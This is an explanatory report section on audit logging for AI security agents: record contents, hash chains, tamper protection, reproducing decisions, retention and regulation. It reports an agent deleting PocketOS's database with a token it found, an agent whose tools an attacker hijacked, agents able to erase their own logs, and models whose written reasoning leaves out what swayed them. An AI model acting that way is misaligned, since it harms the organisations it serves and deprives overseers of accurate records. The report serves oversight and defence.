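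Undoing an action may also be too late to restore what somebody lost. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cites a news report about an AI assistant that, while booking gym classes, removed another customer from a waiting list and then couldn't reverse it. Even if the gym had put the customer back on the list, the class might have been full by then. Similarly, reconnecting a laptop at six doesn't help an employee who had to submit a bid by five.

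Dependencies can also make the worst case much worse than the policy's owners expect. Suppose one of the first five workstations the agent isolates prints the warehouse's shipping labels, and 30 packers can't work without it. Four hours of their time costs $6,000, which raises the worst case for the first hour from $1,000 to $7,000. A planned ten-minute isolation during a shift would have revealed the dependency for about $250 of the packers' time, and the company could then have put the workstation on the excluded list.

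## Logging inputs, decisions and actions

If an agent wrongly isolates the workstation that prints a warehouse's shipping labels, the company will want to know why. The log might contain only "03:14 UTC, containment agent isolated WS-0412, success", which doesn't show what evidence the agent had, how confident it was, or which rule let it act without human approval.

The line still nearly meets the US government's standard for log contents. NIST's control AU-3, reproduced in The Art of Service's *AU-3 Content of Audit Records*, requires a record to establish what type of event occurred, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome, and who or what was involved. That is often enough for ordinary software, because an investigator can read the code to see why the software acted. An AI agent's decision also depends on its model, its prompt and everything it read beforehand, so the record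 must preserve those too.

### A complete record for one patch

The fictional example record below covers a patch for the flaw described earlier, in which a program reserves 256 bytes for a name and crashes when it receives a longer one.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case and trigger | Case 207, nightly scan, 3 November 2026, 02:10 UTC |
| Inputs and sources | Source code (exact version), the finder's crash test, the project's security document (version 12), with a hash of each |
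| Model and prompt | Exact model version, prompt version 31, sampling settings |
| Tools called | Read four files, edited one, ran 212 ordinary tests and three exploit variants, with every result |
| Output and score | Patch that rejects names longer than 256 bytes, 93% estimated chance that it is sound |
| Threshold in force | At least 90% before a patch goes to a reviewer |
| Policy rule | Change policy version 9, rule 4: a named person must approve changes to customer-facing code |
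| What the reviewer saw | Line-by-line change, test results, validator's verdict and score, on screen for 11 minutes |
| Decision and reason | J. Silva, application engineer, approved at 10:42: "Stops all three exploits, normal sign-ups still work" |
| Exact change | Hash of the installed patch, identical to the approved one, on 5% of servers at 11:00 |
| Result | Original exploit failed at 11:20, a customer's data import failed at 11:34 |
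| Rollback | Automatic at 11:36, old version running at 11:38, flaw open again, Silva alerted |

The record must include the threshold and policy rule in force that day. If the team raised the threshold to 95% in December, an auditor who looked up the current setting would wrongly conclude that the patch should never have reached Silva. The record must also include a copy of what was on Silva's screen, because a linked page might be updated later.

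*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that current logs tend to omit this human part of a decision. They cover inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors, but many serious failures come from confusion over who was supposed to check what. The paper proposes also logging each handover of authority, each point of human oversight and who owned the final decision. Its examples are an invented hiring process and a court case about an airline's chatbot, so nobody has yet shown that these fields help in a SOC. However, they take little storage, and nobody can recover them later if they weren't logged.

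A record should also identify who or what asked the agent to act. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a purchasing agent with broad access to a company's financial systems. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then modifies contracts and approves payments through the agent. The logs look legitimate because they show only a trusted agent's actions. If they also showed that each request came from the minor tool, investigators could start there.

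When several agents share a job, each may keep its own log. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes whoever runs the software that coordinates the agents responsible for keeping their logs coherent. In practice, every agent's entries could carry the same case number so an investigator can put them in order.

### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

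An agent that can edit its own log can erase the record of its mistakes, and so could an attacker who controls the agent. The Five Eyes agencies therefore want to deny agents write access to logs and require a person to approve any deletion. A separate program can still keep the log if all the agent's requests pass through it and it records each one before forwarding it.

If that program can't save a record to the main log, blocking the action is the safer choice for a patch, which can usually wait. For an infected laptop, the program could save the record on its own disk, allow the isolation and copy the record to the main log later.

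NIST's control AU-9, as reproduced by Open Security Architecture, includes further protections for logs. An organisation can store logs on a physically separate system, restrict who manages them, and write them to hardware-enforced write-once media. It can also require two people to authorise moving or deleting records. Separate storage matters most for security agents, because an intruder who controls a server can usually alter the logs on it.

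A digital signature shows that the holder of a secret key signed a record and that nobody has changed it since. Open Security Architecture's *AU-10 Non-repudiation* describes a NIST control that requires irrefutable evidence of who took certain actions, which can include approvals. Silva's signature on the patch would be good evidence that Silva approved it, unless the whole team shared one account or the agent could use Silva's key.

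### What a hash chain detects

Signatures on individual records don't reveal that somebody has removed a record. A hash chain can, because each record's hash includes the previous one:

hash of record n = H(hash of record n − 1, n, contents of record n)

H is the function that computes each record's fingerprint, or hash. Suppose record 2 is Silva's approval and record 3 is the installation. If somebody changes the approval time, record 2 no longer matches its stored hash. If they recompute that hash, record 3 no longer matches, because its hash was computed from the old one. Removing record 2 also causes a mismatch at record 3.

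*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a working hash-chained log that adds a record for every decision about an agent's tool use. A checking program recomputes the chain from the start and reports the first break, including whether a record is missing or altered. Somebody with full control of the database could still change a record and recompute every later hash, leaving the chain consistent. To expose this, the operator regularly saves the latest hash somewhere that person can't alter. If the operator saves it every hour, only changes to records added since the last save can go unnoticed.

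| What somebody does | Chain alone | Latest hash also saved elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Edits, removes or reorders older records | Detects it | Detects it |
| Edits a record and recomputes all later hashes | Misses it | Detects it if a saved hash covers the record |
| Removes only the newest records | Misses it | Detects it if a saved hash covers them |
| Writes a false record in the first place | Misses it | Misses it |
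| Takes an action that nobody records | Misses it | Misses it |

The last two rows describe the important limits. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which presents another such system, states that the system doesn't guarantee that every event reaches the recorder. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and false entries in a log kept by an agent's own software. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, as expected mathematically, because a chain can only protect what is written to it. A log kept outside the software flagged all 28, but this small test with planted errors doesn't show how often an outside log would work in practice.

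An outside log also misses any action that bypasses it. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database used a token it had found in a file to contact the hosting company directly. A recorder built into PocketOS's approved tools might have missed the deletion, but the hosting company's log could have recorded it. A team can catch such gaps by comparing its agent's records with those of the systems the agent changes. If the firewall's log shows 14 rule changes on a day when the agent's log shows 13, somebody should track down the extra change.

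According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, one authentic record of a forbidden action, together with a complete list of the agent's permissions, is enough to prove that an agent broke a rule. Proving that it didn't requires independent records that would have shown any violation, so a company can't do this with only its agent's signed log.

### Investigating a bad action

The record for case 207 helps explain why the customer's import failed. The customer's software pads every name with spaces to 300 bytes. The old code removed the spaces before storing the name, but the patch checked the length first and rejected the name. The list of tool calls shows that the agent never opened the file that handles imports, and the saved copy of Silva's screen shows no test with a padded name.

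Using those two entries, the team can add padded names to the tests, require the agent to read every file that calls the code it changes, and search for other patches that used prompt version 31 and moved a length check. Without the entries, the team might have blamed Silva for carelessness and added a second reviewer, who would have seen the same incomplete evidence.

### Recalibrating scores from outcomes

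A team can use its records to recalibrate the scores because each record links a score to a result. The result often arrives weeks later, and editing the old record would break the hash chain, so the system adds the result as a new entry with the same case number. Each entry also needs the raw score and the model version, or the team could recalibrate a new model's scores using an old model's errors.

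Missing outcomes can make the scores look better than they are. Suppose 200 patches scored above 90%. Reviewers rejected 20 and approved 180, nine of which later had to be rolled back. Of the 180 deployed patches, 171 (95%) were sound. The share of all 200 that were sound could be anywhere from 85.5%, if every rejected patch was bad, to 95.5%, if every one was good. The reviewers' recorded reasons can narrow that range, because "breaks password reset" is evidence that a patch was unsound, while "duplicate of another patch" isn't.

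### Finding reviewers who approve everything

Records let a team compare a reviewer's decisions with those of colleagues, which is fairer than judging the reviewer by a raw approval rate. Suppose a team assigns proposals at random and its members reject 5% on average. The chance that a typical reviewer would approve 100 in a row is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, so a run that long is a good reason to look more closely at the reviewer's decisions.

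It isn't proof, though, because in a team of 20 equally careful reviewers, there is about an 11% chance that at least one will have such a run by luck. The manager could then check whether the reviewer opened the evidence and how long it stayed on screen. Three seconds is strong evidence that nobody read a long patch, but 11 minutes is only weak evidence that somebody did, since the reviewer may have been doing something else. Planting bad proposals would be a more direct test.

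### Why a rerun may give a different answer

An investigator may not be able to reproduce an agent's decision by giving the same model the same prompt. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may act differently even when prompts appear identical, because of randomness in the model, differences in the surrounding context, or changes in the environment. For example, an agent that looks up an internet address may get a different answer from the one it got months earlier. The vendor may also have withdrawn the old model.

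A model can give different answers to the same prompt even with deliberate randomness turned off. A model normally picks each word at random, weighted by probability, but operators can make it always pick the most likely one. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt through an open-weight model 1,000 times at this setting and got 80 different answers. The server groups requests from different users, and the size of the group slightly changes how it rounds its calculations. This can change one word, and everything after it may then differ. He also showed that a redesigned server can return identical answers every time, but a company that rents a model can't redesign the vendor's servers.

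*AUDITA* (2026) uses an approach from older research on distributed computing, recording the random seed (the number from which software generates its random choices) and a hash of the model. These records help companies that run their own models, but companies that use a vendor's model may not have access to the seed or the hash.

The investigator can still replay the rest of the decision by feeding the saved tool results through the recorded threshold and policy rule, which always give the same answer. In case 207, 93% was above the 90% threshold, and rule 4 sent the patch to a named person. The saved output, not a new one, is the evidence of what the model proposed. Any rerun of the agent should use a sandbox with no working credentials, or the agent might repeat the harmful action.

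Reruns can also show how consistently an agent makes a decision. If it isolated a workstation in November but proposes isolation in only three of 20 reruns with the same saved evidence, its original decision was probably unstable, and other decisions based on similar evidence are worth checking.

### How far to trust the agent's written reasoning

Australian Government guidance for public agencies calls for auditable reasoning logs to support human review and accountability. The Singapore Consensus proposes that logs include rejected plans and how the information an agent retrieved influenced its decisions. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but that text may not fully explain the answer.

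A model's written reasoning can leave out what changed its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that an expert favoured a certain answer. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Both models are old, and newer ones may do better. The questions weren't security alerts, but the hint resembles a log entry that an attacker plants to make a login look approved.

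Citations in an agent's reasoning have a similar weakness. The Five Eyes agencies note that an agent with access to documents may still rely on what its model learned in training, often without making this clear. They recommend recording which tools the agent used and what it retrieved. This record is firmer evidence than the agent's own account of what information it had available, but it doesn't show which items influenced its decision.

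Removing a piece of evidence and rerunning the agent is a better test of whether it mattered than reading the agent's written reasoning. Suppose an agent dismissed a suspicious login, and the evidence included a note that read "approved by IT". If the agent escalates the login in one of 20 reruns with the note and in 18 of 20 without it, the note almost certainly caused the dismissal, even if the agent never mentioned it in its written reasoning. The written reasoning is still worth keeping because reviewers can use it to choose which items to remove first.

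### Volume, secrets and personal data

Complete records are large. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, each with 2 megabytes of prompts, tool results and reasoning, it produces 20 gigabytes of records a day, or 7.3 terabytes a year. Core records like the one for case 207, without the full text, might need 5 kilobytes each, or about 18 gigabytes a year in total.

A few terabytes of logs are affordable to store, but nobody can read them all. The Five Eyes agencies describe agents' logs as often repetitive and loosely structured, and recommend combining human review with automated analysis. An investigator who opens the core record first and follows links to the full data can leave most of it unread. Using another AI to summarise the logs also saves time, but any instructions an attacker hid in them will also reach that AI.

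Full logs also capture sensitive information. An agent's prompt may include passwords or API tokens, and the emails it checks for phishing may discuss somebody's illness or salary. In its discussion of log contents, reproduced in *AU-3 Content of Audit Records*, NIST tells organisations to consider the privacy risks of what their records reveal. A log that holds all this is also an obvious target for theft.

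Logging software can replace known kinds of secrets with labels before it writes a record, so that an investigator can see that the same token appeared twice without learning what it was. Because the software will miss secrets it doesn't recognise, *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the contents of every record by default and lets the operator disclose individual events to an auditor.

*aiAuthZ* makes it possible to delete personal data without breaking a chain that exposes deletions. It computes each record's hash from a fingerprint of the sensitive text instead of the text itself. The system can later erase the encrypted text and leave the rest of the record, and the chain still verifies. If the text is short, such as a phone number, anybody can recover it from the fingerprint by computing the fingerprint of every possible number until one matches. Adding a random value to the text before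 computing the fingerprint, and erasing that value along with the text, would prevent this. The system also has to erase any backup copies.

### Full capture or tiered retention

An organisation can keep all data for the same period or keep full data longer only where it is most likely to matter. In the tiered scheme below, the company keeps core records for a year and full data for 30 days, except for 5% of actions, whose full data it also keeps for a year. These are high-impact actions, rejections, rollbacks and a random sample.

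| | Everything for a year | Tiered |
|---|---|---|
| Storage, at 10,000 actions a day | 7.3 terabytes | About 1 terabyte |
| Full data that a thief could steal | A year of every action | A month of most actions, a year of 5% |
| Evidence for a mistake found after six months | All of it | Core record, with full data only for the 5% |

The tiered scheme suits patches, because faulty ones tend to fail soon after installation. It works much less well for dismissed alerts, because breaches take an average of 204 days to identify and the company would usually have deleted the evidence long before anyone knew a dismissal was wrong. Keeping full data on dismissed alerts for a year would fix this, but it would use up much of the saving if dismissals make up most of the agent's work.

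*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) gives operators two options for removing whole records from a log. They can keep enough of the old hashes to check the remaining records, or accept a date before which nobody can verify that the log is complete.

### What the rules require

The non-binding Five Eyes guidance has the most specific advice on agents. It recommends that developers turn on comprehensive logging by default, record tool use in human-readable form, and keep a unified log of exchanges between agents. It recommends that operators monitor an agent's internal processes as well as its inputs and outputs, log every change to its identity or privileges, and use several independent monitoring systems to check agents' reports against system logs.

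US federal systems must apply NIST's controls, with the required set depending on how much harm a failure would do, and many other organisations adopt them by choice. The controls also include logging every use of privileged functions, which would cover an agent that changes access rights or firewall rules. The set for high-impact systems includes storing logs on a separate system, but write-once media and requiring two people to approve deletions are optional.

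None of these controls mentions prompts or model versions. NIST's planned versions of the controls for AI agents may cover them, but by late October 2026 *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* listed only a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI. The project took its new name that month, after an executive order directed federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

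The EU's AI Act has binding logging rules for high-risk systems, a category that excludes most security agents. *Article 12* (European Commission) requires these systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help identify risks and monitor the system in use. The article also sets minimum log contents, including who verified the results, but only for remote biometric identification (*Article 12*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* points out that the article doesn't specify which records would settle a dispute or who should write them.

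Article 19 requires companies that provide high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for organisations that use the systems, unless other laws, especially on data protection, provide otherwise. Banks and other financial firms keep these logs with the documents financial law already requires.

None of the three articles applies yet. European Union amendments signed on 8 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Even once the articles apply, the six-month minimum for keeping logs is shorter than the average time it takes to discover a breach.
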